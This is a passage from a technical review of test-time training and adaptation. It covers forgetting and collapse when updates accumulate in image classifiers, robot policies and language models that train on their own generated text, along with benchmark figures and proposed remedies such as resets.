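The main prediction of the specialisation account held for digits, photographs and text. Local training beat the global model at every size tested, though its advantage shrank as the models got larger. On MNIST, it raised a small network's accuracy from 94.51% to 97.62%, removing 57% of its errors, but removed only 31% of the errors of the stronger network in the table. The two experiments used somewhat different training settings, but the comparison suggests that the gain shrinks by more than it would if stronger networks simply had fewer errors to remove. The advantage also grew slightly with more training data, which gives each input closer neighbours.

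The text experiment applied the method from *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) to Qwen2.5 language models. Hardt and Sun indexed 210 million sequences from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. For each test passage, the system retrieves the 50 most similar sequences and takes one gradient step on each, starting with the most similar. It measures how well the updated model predicts the passage, then restores the original weights.

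Hardt and Sun measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. For a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, this fell from 1.07 to 0.85 across the whole collection and from 1.95 to 0.51 on computer code. Putting the neighbours into the prompt instead gave 1.06 across the collection, although GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved text. Predictions got worse on one of the 22 sources, a set of books, from 0.96 to 1.00.

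Much of that gain probably came from new information in the neighbours, because GPT-2 had not trained on the Pile's code. GPT-Neo, which had trained on the entire Pile, gained less, and its result is better evidence for specialisation. The Qwen2.5 experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because it does not establish that those models had already trained on the retrieved text.

Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the method with 20 neighbours and found the same pattern, with the largest gains on specialised text such as code. They also found gains for a newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the method took about 130 seconds per passage of mathematics on their hardware. These experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they solved more problems. Because the weights were reset after each passage, the scores also can't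 show how training on code affects a model's predictions of legal text.

### Puzzles with different rules

The best-known success of per-input updates is on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each puzzle, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full public validation set of 400 puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. Using another team's model brought the score to 53.0%, and adding a system that writes programs brought it to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their training.

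On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry of December 2026 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). High scores also no longer require updating weights on each puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. The system learns each game by keeping notes and reusable scripts in files, without training any weights on the test games.

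Akyürek and colleagues trained a single adapter on the examples from all the ARC puzzles together, and their 1-billion-parameter model solved seven fewer of the 80 test puzzles than with separate adapters, a drop of 24%. On the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the difference to ARC puzzles all looking alike, which makes it hard for the model to tell which rule applies and causes the updates to conflict. The BIG-Bench tasks come with different written instructions, and some of them need the same skill. Training on logic puzzles about five objects also helped with puzzles about three, without harming performance on a word-sorting task.

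An update from one example can sometimes help with many others. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model's performance on other problems from the same dataset. The paper's own method, TTT-Discover, also trains on one problem, but it is designed to find one exceptional solution to that problem rather than to improve the model in general. The kind of training may also matter. *Learning on the Job* (2025), which adapts models to a chosen set of target tasks, found that imitating expert solutions often lowered performance at first and used reinforcement learning instead.

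### Why many methods discard the update

A gain on the input that prompted an update is therefore not evidence that the model is better overall. An operator who looked only at the target images would see MNIST accuracy rise from 98.57% to 99.01% and might decide to keep the latest head. That head would misclassify most later digits, judging by the ten heads that Hübotter and colleagues tested.

Hardt and Sun reset the model after each passage for a related reason. They argue that letting changes accumulate would make sense only if the next input resembled the current one. That may be true of a camera in steady fog, but not of a public chatbot that gets a tax question after a poem. Methods that keep their updates over a long stream also risk building up small errors.

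Discarding the update after each request means that every request starts from the same weights. The order of requests then doesn't matter, and one user's text can't influence another user's answer through the weights, provided the reset is complete. A system that restores the weights but keeps altered normalisation statistics, or the running averages that some training algorithms store, still carries information from one request to the next. A server that handles several requests at once also has to give each its own copy of whatever the update changes, which is easier with a small adapter than with a whole network.

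Resetting the weights after a request doesn't protect the request that triggered the update. Its answer comes from weights that existed only for that request and that evaluators of the original model never tested. If a user asks for a long report to be translated and its figures added up, an update that improves the translation could cause errors in the sums. A reset also can't recall an email the model has sent or correct a file it has changed. If the system saves a wrong answer to memory or later trains on it, the error can return after the reset.

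An operator can also keep local updates but restrict where they apply. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on MNIST by dividing the training images into clusters and training a separate head for each. Each new image goes to the head whose cluster is nearest. As the number of heads grew, accuracy approached that of training a new head for every image, while the compute needed to answer stayed close to that of the global model. This depends on sending each image to a suitable head, since a specialised head may do badly on images from outside its cluster.

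## Do models forget or collapse when updates accumulate?

If an operator keeps updates instead of resetting the model, each gradient step starts from weights changed by earlier steps. Image classifiers updated this way have both forgotten and collapsed, sometimes within one pass through a standard benchmark, but other experiments with the same methods found no damage. The outcome seems to depend mainly on how many steps the model took and how accurate its predictions were during them.

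### How errors compound

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each update into two parts:

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + dₙ + εₙ

Here dₙ is the step the model would take if it had the right labels, and εₙ is the error that comes from learning from its own wrong predictions. These errors are related from one step to the next, because εₙ changes the weights that produce the predictions behind εₙ₊₁. If they were unrelated, many would cancel. For example, when Tent increases a classifier's confidence that a wolf is a dog, the same step may also make the classifier more likely to predict "dog" for other images. It then makes more wrong "dog" predictions on the next batch and learns from those too.

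Small batches make this worse, because the mean and variance of two images are poor estimates of the mean and variance of the whole stream. Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes. Tent's error was 23.1% with batches of 16, 51.4% with batches of four and 82.6% with batches of two, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network. A batch that contains only trucks causes a different problem, because normalisation subtracts whatever the images have in common, including some of what marks them as trucks.

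Poor batch statistics can't be the only cause, though. The same researchers ran Tent on a vision transformer in *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026). Its normalisation layers treat each image separately and use no batch statistics, yet its error on ImageNet-C still rose from 53.9% with batches of 128 to 89.9% with batches of four. Without adaptation, the error was 62.1%. A gradient computed from four images is noisier, and smaller batches mean more steps for the same number of images. On a different network, also with batches of four, reducing the learning rate to a tenth cut Tent's error from 87.8% to 57.4%.

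In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) followed ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as a classifier adapted to a long stream in which every class was equally common. The classifier's predictions were varied at first, but the variety shrank abruptly, and eventually the classifier stopped using any of the ten labels.

### Four remedies

The best-known remedies date from 2022 and 2023, and each targets a different part of this process. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes the first three.

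To keep bad examples out of the update, **EATA** skips images whose predictions have high entropy or resemble those it has already learned from. Confident mistakes still pass the entropy filter because their entropy is low. To prevent forgetting, EATA also penalizes changes to important weights, measuring importance by the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight.

**SAR** also skips high-entropy images, because they tend to produce large, noisy gradients. For the images that remain, it solves

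minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + Δ)

where H is the entropy of the prediction. SAR looks for the small weight change Δ that raises the entropy most, and then reduces the entropy at that worst nearby point. This favours flat regions, where a later noisy step changes the predictions less. If the loss still falls to a suspiciously low level, SAR restores the model.

**CoTTA** uses two copies of the model. The student learns from the predictions of a teacher, averaged over altered copies of each image, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

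teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

With the usual β of 0.999, one bad step hardly changes the teacher's weights. To limit forgetting, CoTTA also restores randomly chosen weights to their original values at every step, regardless of their importance.

**RDumb** (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) restores all the original weights at a fixed interval, typically every 1,000 steps. This erases any errors that have built up, without trying to detect them.

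CoTTA's averaged teacher mostly delays the problem rather than preventing it. After n steps, the original weights' direct share of the teacher is βⁿ. With β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, along with any errors they had learned.

Sójka and colleagues ran a classifier through ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions 20 times, using CoTTA's teacher and loss but not its random restoration. Accuracy averaged 27.3% over a single pass and 7.9% over all 20, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. With a teacher that never changed, the student averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. The full CoTTA method, with a teacher that updated more slowly (β of 0.9999), beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but was far less accurate over 100, so the shorter test would have favoured the wrong setting.

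### Results on long streams

Most of the original scores for these methods come from streams too short to show such effects. Lim and colleagues retested the methods on CCC, a benchmark built from ImageNet-C in which one corruption fades out as another fades in. Their plots cover up to 110,000 batches, normally of 64 images each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 classifier at three levels of difficulty.

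| Method | Main protection | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | Averaged teacher, random restoration | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | Filtering, flat minima, recovery | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty) | Filtering | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | Filtering, penalty on important weights | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ETA with RDumb | Filtering, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
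| ETA with ASR | Filtering, partial resets when needed | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | Blending in the original weights | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with ASR | Blending, partial resets when needed | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

EATA is ETA with a penalty on changing important weights. Over a long run, the penalty doubles accuracy at the medium level but barely changes it at the hard level, where both methods end up below the unadapted model. Researchers in this field usually define collapse as falling below the unadapted model, which gives odd results on such a hard test. SAR has not collapsed by that definition, but at 2.0% accuracy it is no more useful than the methods that have.

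RDumb avoids total failure at the hard level, but many of its resets lower accuracy at first. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset of ETA. About 60% of the resets helped, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40% hurt, by 11.6 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about two points at first. RDumb still raised accuracy over the whole run from 0.3% to 9.8%, because the model stayed collapsed without resets. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, a fifth of the time until the next reset.

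Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR, resets only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities p and computes

C = Σ p(c) log p(c)

C is the negative of the entropy, so it rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate on one class. When C exceeds its running average, ASR restores the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels is expected to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers ASR restores. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards the values learned before the reset. About 38% of ASR's resets were still harmful, but the average loss was only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

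Accuracy depends on both when a model is reset and how much of it is reset. With ROID at the hard level, the complete method reached 21.4% on one version of the stream. Accuracy fell to 17.2% with resets at a fixed interval and to 16.0% when each reset restored every layer. Fixed resets can also reduce accuracy when conditions change at irregular times. On a version of the hard stream where corruptions lasted for random periods, RDumb's fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

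Lim and colleagues describe their best hard-level result as a 44% relative improvement. Accuracy rose from 15.4% to 22.2%, so the classifier still gets more than three-quarters of the images wrong. They also chose ASR's settings using part of the hard benchmark, where its advantage was largest. On a vision transformer, ASR beat RDumb at the hard level by only 1.2 points when both used ETA, and by 2.4 points when both used ROID. The evidence for resetting is therefore much stronger than the evidence for ASR's way of timing resets.

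### A stream that did not collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha reported a more reassuring result in August 2026. They compared Tent with new statistics alone on all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C. For each combination, they started with a fresh copy of the network and ran 10,000 images in batches of 200, or 50 updates. They also tested their own version of EATA.

Adaptation helped most where the unadapted network did worst. Tent raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest corruption strength and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the most severe. It gained 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital distortions such as JPEG compression, and 5 on weather effects. On the hardest combination, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0% with Tent and to 63.7% with new statistics alone.

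The harm was small by comparison. Tent's largest reported loss was 1.14 points, on the mildest brightness change. Using new statistics without the gradient step lost 0.79 points there, so the gradient step added 0.35 points to the loss.

EATA did almost nothing beyond updating the statistics, and its accuracy differed from that of the statistics-only method by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filters rejected too many images. The redundancy filter is probably responsible, because their version rejects any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, a fully confident prediction of any one class has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter rejects it. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be about 0.03 and the image would pass.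 A threshold that works for ImageNet may therefore leave EATA with very few images to learn from on CIFAR-10.

The long-stream test cycled through six severe corruptions for 256 batches without a reset. Each corruption lasted 32 batches, so only Gaussian noise and motion blur appeared twice. None of the methods collapsed. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% the first time to 76.37% the second, after 160 batches of other corruptions. Its accuracy on motion blur rose from 86.52% to 86.67%.

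Only Tent's result provides much evidence about accumulated updates. The statistics-only method computes fresh statistics for every batch, so it can't accumulate errors. EATA scored the same to two decimal places on both occurrences of each corruption, which suggests that it was barely updating here too. The statistics-only method also repeated its scores exactly, so the second occurrence probably used the same images as the first. If so, Tent's two-point gain may come partly from having already trained on those images.

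### Why some streams collapse and others don't

The stream was short. The paper does not give its batch size, but the reported percentages fit batches of 64, which would mean 256 gradient steps on about 16,000 images. Sójka and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall after two or three passes through ImageNet-C, which is at least 150,000 images at the usual 5,000 per corruption.

Kim and colleagues also ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C without resets, which makes their study a closer comparison. They apparently used the same pretrained network, since the unadapted errors match to within 0.01 points. Tent's error was 65% during the first corruption, Gaussian noise, and about 91% by the last, slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes. They seem to have used batches of four images, which means 2,500 steps per corruption instead of 32. The learning rates may also have differed. Tent can therefore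 be stable for a few hundred steps with reasonable batches and still collapse on the same data under other settings.

Adapting for a long time does not by itself cause collapse. Lim and colleagues also repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. The accuracy of ETA, whose only protection is its filter, rose from 30.6% in the first round to 35.8% in the last. On four other kinds of image, such as different artistic styles, its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2% over 20 rounds. Lim and colleagues suggest that the second test may be more prone to collapse because it has only 109 classes, which makes skewed predictions more likely.

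Collapse also depends on how often the model is right. ETA keeps 43% accuracy on the easy version of CCC but collapses completely on the hard one. Low accuracy before adaptation does not always lead to collapse, though. The unadapted network was only 3% accurate on the four repeated corruptions, but ETA averaged 31% in its first round, so the model soon had many correct predictions to learn from.

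An unbalanced order of images can be less harmful than the truck example suggests. When Lim and colleagues arranged a long ImageNet-C stream so that images of the same class often arrived together, EATA, SAR and CoTTA each lost less than 0.3 points. Those batches presumably still mixed many classes, and a camera pointed at one road all night could produce more unbalanced batches.

### Keeping new learning apart from old weights

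Accuracy on the stream does not show whether a model has forgotten its original task, so Kim and colleagues ran a classifier through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C and tested it on the original, clean data after each one. With Tent, the error on clean data rose from 26.7% after the first corruption to 48.4% after the last. Tent's average error over the stream was 40.9%, still better than the unadapted network's 46.8%. But by the final corruption Tent was doing worse, with an error of 57.3% against the unadapted network's 42.4%.

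CoTTA did not forget in this way, but its error on clean data stayed at about 34%, compared with about 28% for the statistics-only method.

AcTTA, the method proposed in that paper, leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts its activation functions. These are the fixed rules that a network applies to its internal signals between layers. The common ReLU function, for example, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. AcTTA replaces such a function φ(x) with

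g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ₋ + (λ₊ − λ₋)σ(β(x − c))](x − c)

where σ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply it switches. The number c moves the threshold, while λ₋ and λ₊ change the slope below and above it. All three start at zero, which gives back the original function. With AcTTA, the error on clean data was 28.4% after the first corruption and 28.3% after the last, and the average error on the stream fell to 34.9%. More freedom did not always help. Adapting half of the activation functions gave an error of 34.1% in a separate test, and adapting all of them gave 45.0%.

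Buffer layers confine new learning to a separate component. Kim and colleagues' 2025 design adds small convolutions, which combine signals from neighbouring parts of the image, alongside the early layers of the network. It multiplies the buffer's output by a learned factor and adds the result to the original signal. On the CIFAR-10-C stream where Tent collapsed to an average error of 86.9%, adding buffers reduced its error to 29.2%. The buffers made little difference to methods that were already stable, such as SAR and ROID.

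On CIFAR-100-C, however, Tent collapsed even with buffers, reaching an error of 97.7% although the original weights never changed. The network's output depends on the sum of the old signal and the buffer's, so a bad enough buffer can ruin it. Because the old weights are intact, an operator can recover the original model by removing the buffer, but the model may still give bad answers while the buffer is attached.

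*Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It adds a narrow feed-forward block beside each existing one and trains the new block to predict a long text as the model reads it. It copies the new block's input weights from the units that the text activates most strongly and sets its output weights to zero, so the block has no effect at first. A scaling factor and limits on the size of the weights then restrict how much the block can change the model's output.

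To measure forgetting, Lu and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model memorise a whole book and then take MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared Locas with TempLoRA, which trains LoRA adapters on the text as the model reads. Accuracy started at 60.4% and fell to 60.2% with Locas and 59.8% with TempLoRA. With much larger memories, accuracy fell to 60.3% with Locas and 59.2% with TempLoRA.

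The Locas paper attributes the difference to the separate block. But Locas also limits its weights and output and, in the first comparison, adds far fewer parameters (11 million against 73 million). The large Locas memory, at 88 million parameters, is closer in size to the smaller TempLoRA adapter and still did half a point better, so size probably doesn't explain the difference, but the limits on the weights and output might. These results are net changes after a single book, and a hundred books might do more damage.

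Low forgetting is also easier to achieve if the model learns little. In a separate test on long conversations, the same model scored 37.3 out of 100 on questions about single facts when it could read the conversation. It scored 6.8 with only the Locas memory and 5.6 with neither. Locas helped more when the model could also read the conversation, raising the score from 37.3 to 41.6.

### Robots that return to flat ground

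All the weights in a robot's policy can change without any visible forgetting, at least in one simulated test. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) adapted walking robots to slippery or rocky ground and to extra weight on the body or a leg. Each robot had two networks, trained by reinforcement learning: a policy that chooses the movements and a critic that estimates how well they will turn out. Most operators discard the critic after training. Alfarra and colleagues kept it fixed and, every 128 control steps, took one gradient step on the whole policy to raise the critic's estimate. Their full method, TEMPO, also favours actions the critic is less certain about and concentrates on situations the critic rates as poor.

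The forgetting test gradually increased the weight on a simulated four-legged robot's body or leg while TEMPO adapted its policy. The weight was then removed, the robot was put back on flat ground, and adaptation was stopped. The adapted policies immediately matched the original one. In a separate check, adapting on flat ground from the start also did no harm, and the average reward was 25.6 with or without TEMPO.

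Alfarra and colleagues infer that the updates mainly affected the policy's behaviour in the altered conditions. The fixed critic may be another reason, since a worsening policy cannot corrupt it. The update steps were also small and infrequent. An explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy did not help it adapt. With a 4 kg weight on one leg, the penalty reduced the average return from 16.8 to as low as 15.6.

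The forgetting test covered two kinds of extra weight and one task, walking at a commanded speed. Walking with a load and walking without one are similar skills, so an update for the first may preserve the second. Alfarra and colleagues also put weights on two legs of a real four-legged robot and adapted it for four minutes, which raised its average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. They did not report how it walked after they took the weights off.

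## What happens when a model trains on its own output?

When a language model trains on text it has written, each update affects the text it will train on next, so an error can degrade both the model and its future training data. An image classifier that learns from a wrong label, by contrast, still gets the same next photograph. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem ran this loop on language models for more than 100,000 tokens and measured how well the models could still predict text written by people. Predictions got worse at all three model sizes. At two of those sizes, they also tried having an unchanged copy of the model write the training text, and almost all of the damage disappeared.

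### The loop and its comparison

The main experiments used TTT-E2E on streams of 128 chunks, each 1,024 tokens long. Each stream began with eight chunks from a book in PG-19, a collection of old books, and the model then wrote 105 chunks of its own. After each one, it took a gradient step on what it had just written and used the new weights to write the next chunk. Luo and colleagues call this the Closed Loop.

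The researchers used the other 15 chunks for testing. At intervals, they paused the stream and measured how well the current weights predicted a later passage from the same book. They then restored the weights and the text the model was attending to, so the test passages could not influence what it wrote next.

Long generated text can get worse even if the model learns nothing from it. The comparison condition, Writes Off, therefore also generated and read its own text, but discarded the update after each generated chunk. Both conditions kept the updates from the opening eight chunks of the book. The harm is the difference between the two changes in loss:

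H = (last loss − first loss in the Closed Loop) − (last loss − first loss with Writes Off)

H averaged 3.01 nats per token for the 125-million-parameter model, 6.00 for the 760-million-parameter model and 0.40 for the 3-billion-parameter model, over six books with five runs each. All three 95% intervals exclude zero. With this extra loss, the probability of the correct next token is typically about a twentieth of what it would otherwise be for the smallest model, about a four-hundredth for the middle one and about two-thirds for the largest.

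The largest model degraded least, but this is weak evidence that size protects against degradation, because the middle model did worse than the smallest and the 3-billion-parameter model had a different training history. The damage also depends heavily on the books. In a separate test on four long books, the middle model's final loss was only 1.26 nats above the comparison.

The damage takes time to appear, which may be why an earlier test did not show it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) gave their 3-billion-parameter model 8,000 tokens of a book, had it write another 8,000 and scored the result with a Qwen model. The text scored better than a standard transformer's, and about 20 samples looked reasonable. They called the evaluation limited and suggested training on self-generated text, such as a filtered version of what the model had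 just read, as a promising direction. Writing 8,000 tokens allows only about eight updates, and the later study's Closed Loop and Writes Off also differ little over that span. The earlier test also scored the model's writing, whereas the later study measured predictions of other text.

Luo and colleagues also found the problem outside TTT-E2E, when they used Adam, a standard training algorithm, to update four weight matrices of Qwen3-4B. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates lowered the model's loss by 0.168 nats on human-written text but raised it by 1.231 nats on the model's own text, with an interval from 0.58 to 2.35. At a tenth of that learning rate, the gain on human text was still 0.139 nats, and the harm from the model's own text was too small to distinguish from zero. A small enough step may therefore keep most of the benefit, at least over a stream of this length.

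However, Qwen3-4B was poorly suited to this test because its text was already repetitive. With Writes Off, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure of repeated four-token sequences, and the loop raised this to 0.99. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the loop would affect a model whose text is varied to begin with.

### Separating the causes

To test whether generated text is simply bad training material, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write every chunk while a separate copy trained on the text and kept its updates. This reduced the harm by 98.3%, to 0.052 nats, for the 125-million-parameter model and by 98.8%, to 0.073 nats, for the 760-million-parameter one. The learner still trained on 105 chunks of machine-written text, but its updates no longer affected the text it trained on next. In a similar test on eight books, the frozen copy's text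 scored 0.01 for repetition at the end of the stream, compared with 0.99 in the Closed Loop.

Once the text has degraded, both reading it and learning from it can harm the model's performance. The researchers separated these effects by saving a degraded stream and replaying it to a 125-million-parameter model that had adapted to different books. The model first read the stream without learning from it. The researchers then restored the model's starting state and replayed the same tokens with updates on.

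Reading alone added 1.606 nats to the loss on human-written text. Reading and learning together added 3.874 nats, 2.268 of which came from the updates. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the updates added 0.193 nats beyond the effect of reading. They raised the average loss for all six books that supplied recordings and all six used for testing.

This result is compatible with the small harm from the frozen model's text, because the replayed text was already degraded, while the frozen model kept producing ordinary prose.

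A third experiment measured the effect of a single update. Just before a generated chunk, the researchers copied the model's weights and the text it was attending to. Both copies then processed the chunk, but only one kept the resulting update. In the Closed Loop, keeping the update lowered the loss on the chunk by 0.035 nats and raised the loss on the next human-written passage by 0.038. The increase in loss on human text grew from 0.006 nats for the first generated chunk to 0.113 for the 97th. In models that had discarded their earlier updates, this increase averaged 0.0045 nats and did not grow.

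The gradients help explain this, because a step taken for one text raises the loss on another when their gradients point in opposing directions, as in the geography and arithmetic example. With Writes Off, the gradients for generated and human text were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.005. In the Closed Loop, the average was −0.093, while the gradients for two human-written passages had a cosine of 0.481. Updates with more strongly opposed gradients also tended to do more harm.

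Most of the late harm came from a few streams. When Luo and colleagues replayed eight-chunk passages from different points in 24 recorded streams, the average harm from learning from a passage rose from 0.044 nats at the start to 0.751 near the end. The median fell from 0.042 to 0.006, so an operator who checked one typical late passage would probably find nothing wrong. Twelve of the 72 late measurements exceeded 0.5 nats, all from the same four streams.

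### Why distance moved does not rank the damage

An operator can't tell whether a model is getting worse just by measuring how far its weights have moved. In the eight-book test, the 125-million-parameter model's weights moved furthest when it learned from human text, which was also when it improved.

| Text used for updates after the opening | Distance from the original weights | Final loss compared with Writes Off |
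|---|---|---|
| None (Writes Off) | 0.50% | 0 |
| The model's own text | 0.86% | +2.83 |
| A frozen copy's text | 1.39% | +0.07 |
| Human-written text | 1.76% | −0.35 |

The distances are percentages of the overall size of the original weights. Writes Off has a distance above zero because it kept the updates from the opening chunks.

Under the inner-product approximation used earlier, a weight change's effect on the loss on human text depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its loss on human text is (1, 0). Moving the weights by (0, 2) leaves the loss about the same. The shorter move (0.5, 0) raises it by 0.5, while (−2, 0) lowers it by 2. An alarm based on distance would first have stopped the model that was learning from human text.

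Smaller updates still help when the text comes from the same source. In one test, shrinking every update to a sixteenth of its normal size reduced the harm done by generated text from 1.19 to 0.39 nats, but it also reduced the benefit of human text from 0.092 to 0.041 nats.

### Sampling and resets

The way a model picks its words can feed the loop. These experiments normally used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and draws from a set A of likelier ones that together hold about 95% of the probability. If the model drew from its full distribution p instead, the average gradient step in a given context would be zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

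Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

With truncation, the average step follows ∇log p(A), which gives still more probability to the tokens that the sampler already favours.

This derivation assumes tiny steps and a fixed context, and it only partly predicts the results. Sampling from the full distribution halved the final gap, but the loss was still rising faster than with any other setting tested. Keeping 99% of the probability instead of 95% made the gap slightly larger, at 3.35 nats. Lowering the temperature, which concentrates the choices further, made the gap smaller.

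| Change to the 125-million model's loop | Final gap (nats) | Rise per test near the end (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.01 | 0.134 |
| Sample from the full distribution | 1.45 | 0.198 |
| Lower the temperature to 0.7 | 2.22 | 0.170 |
| Penalise repeated tokens | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| Reset the weights every 32 chunks | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Reset the weights every 8 chunks | 0.175 | 0.006 |

Resetting every eight chunks worked best of these, but it discarded useful learning. On streams of human text, lasting updates lowered the loss by 0.085 nats, while updates with this reset lowered it by 0.0375 nats, or 44.1% as much. The model's attention window is eight chunks long, so weights reset this often can carry little information from text the model can no longer attend to. Carrying that information is the main reason for having fast weights.

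### Human text as an interruption

Human-written text can interrupt the loop without a reset. Luo and colleagues tested this on a separate set of eight long books, where the uninterrupted loop raised the loss by 1.19 nats. They replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with real text, and the model learned from both kinds.

| Human-written chunks | Longest run of generated chunks | Harm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
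| 0 | 105 | 1.19 |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 1.03 |
| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 0.44 |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 0.08 |
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 0.07 |
| 33, in bursts | 12 | 0.72 |

The same 33 chunks of outside text left ten times as much harm when they arrived in bursts than when they were evenly spaced. Eleven evenly spaced chunks did at least as well as 33 in bursts, so the longest stretch without outside text seems to matter more than the total amount.

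Some of the protection comes from reading human text, even without learning from it. When the model did this at every eighth position in another test, the final gap fell from 2.89 to 1.40 nats. The same study proposes Settlement, a check that keeps an update only if it does not worsen predictions on separate human-written text.

### Collapse across generations of models

Researchers had already studied a slower version of this loop, in which each new model trains on text from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later models may produce output that hardly resembles the original data. The team also fine-tuned successive copies of a 125-million-parameter language model and found that performance fell only slightly when they kept a random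 10% of the original data in each round.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained on simple stories got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original stories and all earlier output.

Papers define "collapse" differently, so their results may not be comparable. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to a complete loss of variety. They argue that many of the alarming results depend on discarding all earlier data after each round. Developers rarely do this when they train a new model, but the Closed Loop comes close because each step uses only the latest chunk.

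Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, offer a theory that fits the frozen-generator result. They study networks of models that learn from one another. For linear regression and some broader statistical models, they prove that error stays under control if every source of training data is stable or learns from a stable source, directly or through other models. A frozen model counts as stable even though its output is synthetic. But the theory assumes that every source supplies data in every round, so it does not explain why bursts of human text work worse than even spacing.

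Training on a frozen model's output can improve performance. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They attribute the gain partly to truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens at points where only one continuation makes sense. Truncation may narrow the model's choices repeatedly in the Closed Loop, but here the model trained on a single batch written before any updates.

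### Agents that learn from their own actions

The long-stream results come from models of at most 4 billion parameters continuing old books, and the tests use later passages from the same books. A chatbot differs because its users' messages keep supplying outside text. An agent working alone for hours is closer to the Closed Loop, although its tools and surroundings also supply new information.

Luo and colleagues tested two such agents. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Qwen3-4B learned from its own actions over 900 shopping tasks. It then made a fully correct purchase on 10.5% of test tasks, compared with 16.0% without updates. When a frozen copy chose the actions it learned from, it succeeded on 18.0%. Its average reward, which gives credit for partly suitable products, rose from 0.33 to 0.44 when it learned from its own actions, so an operator watching only the reward would have thought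 the updates were working.

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 86.8% of 134 unfamiliar tasks without updates. When it kept learning from its own actions, two of three runs completed none of them. The result was the same whether the researchers multiplied each weight change by 8 or by 16. Updates without this multiplication might do less damage.

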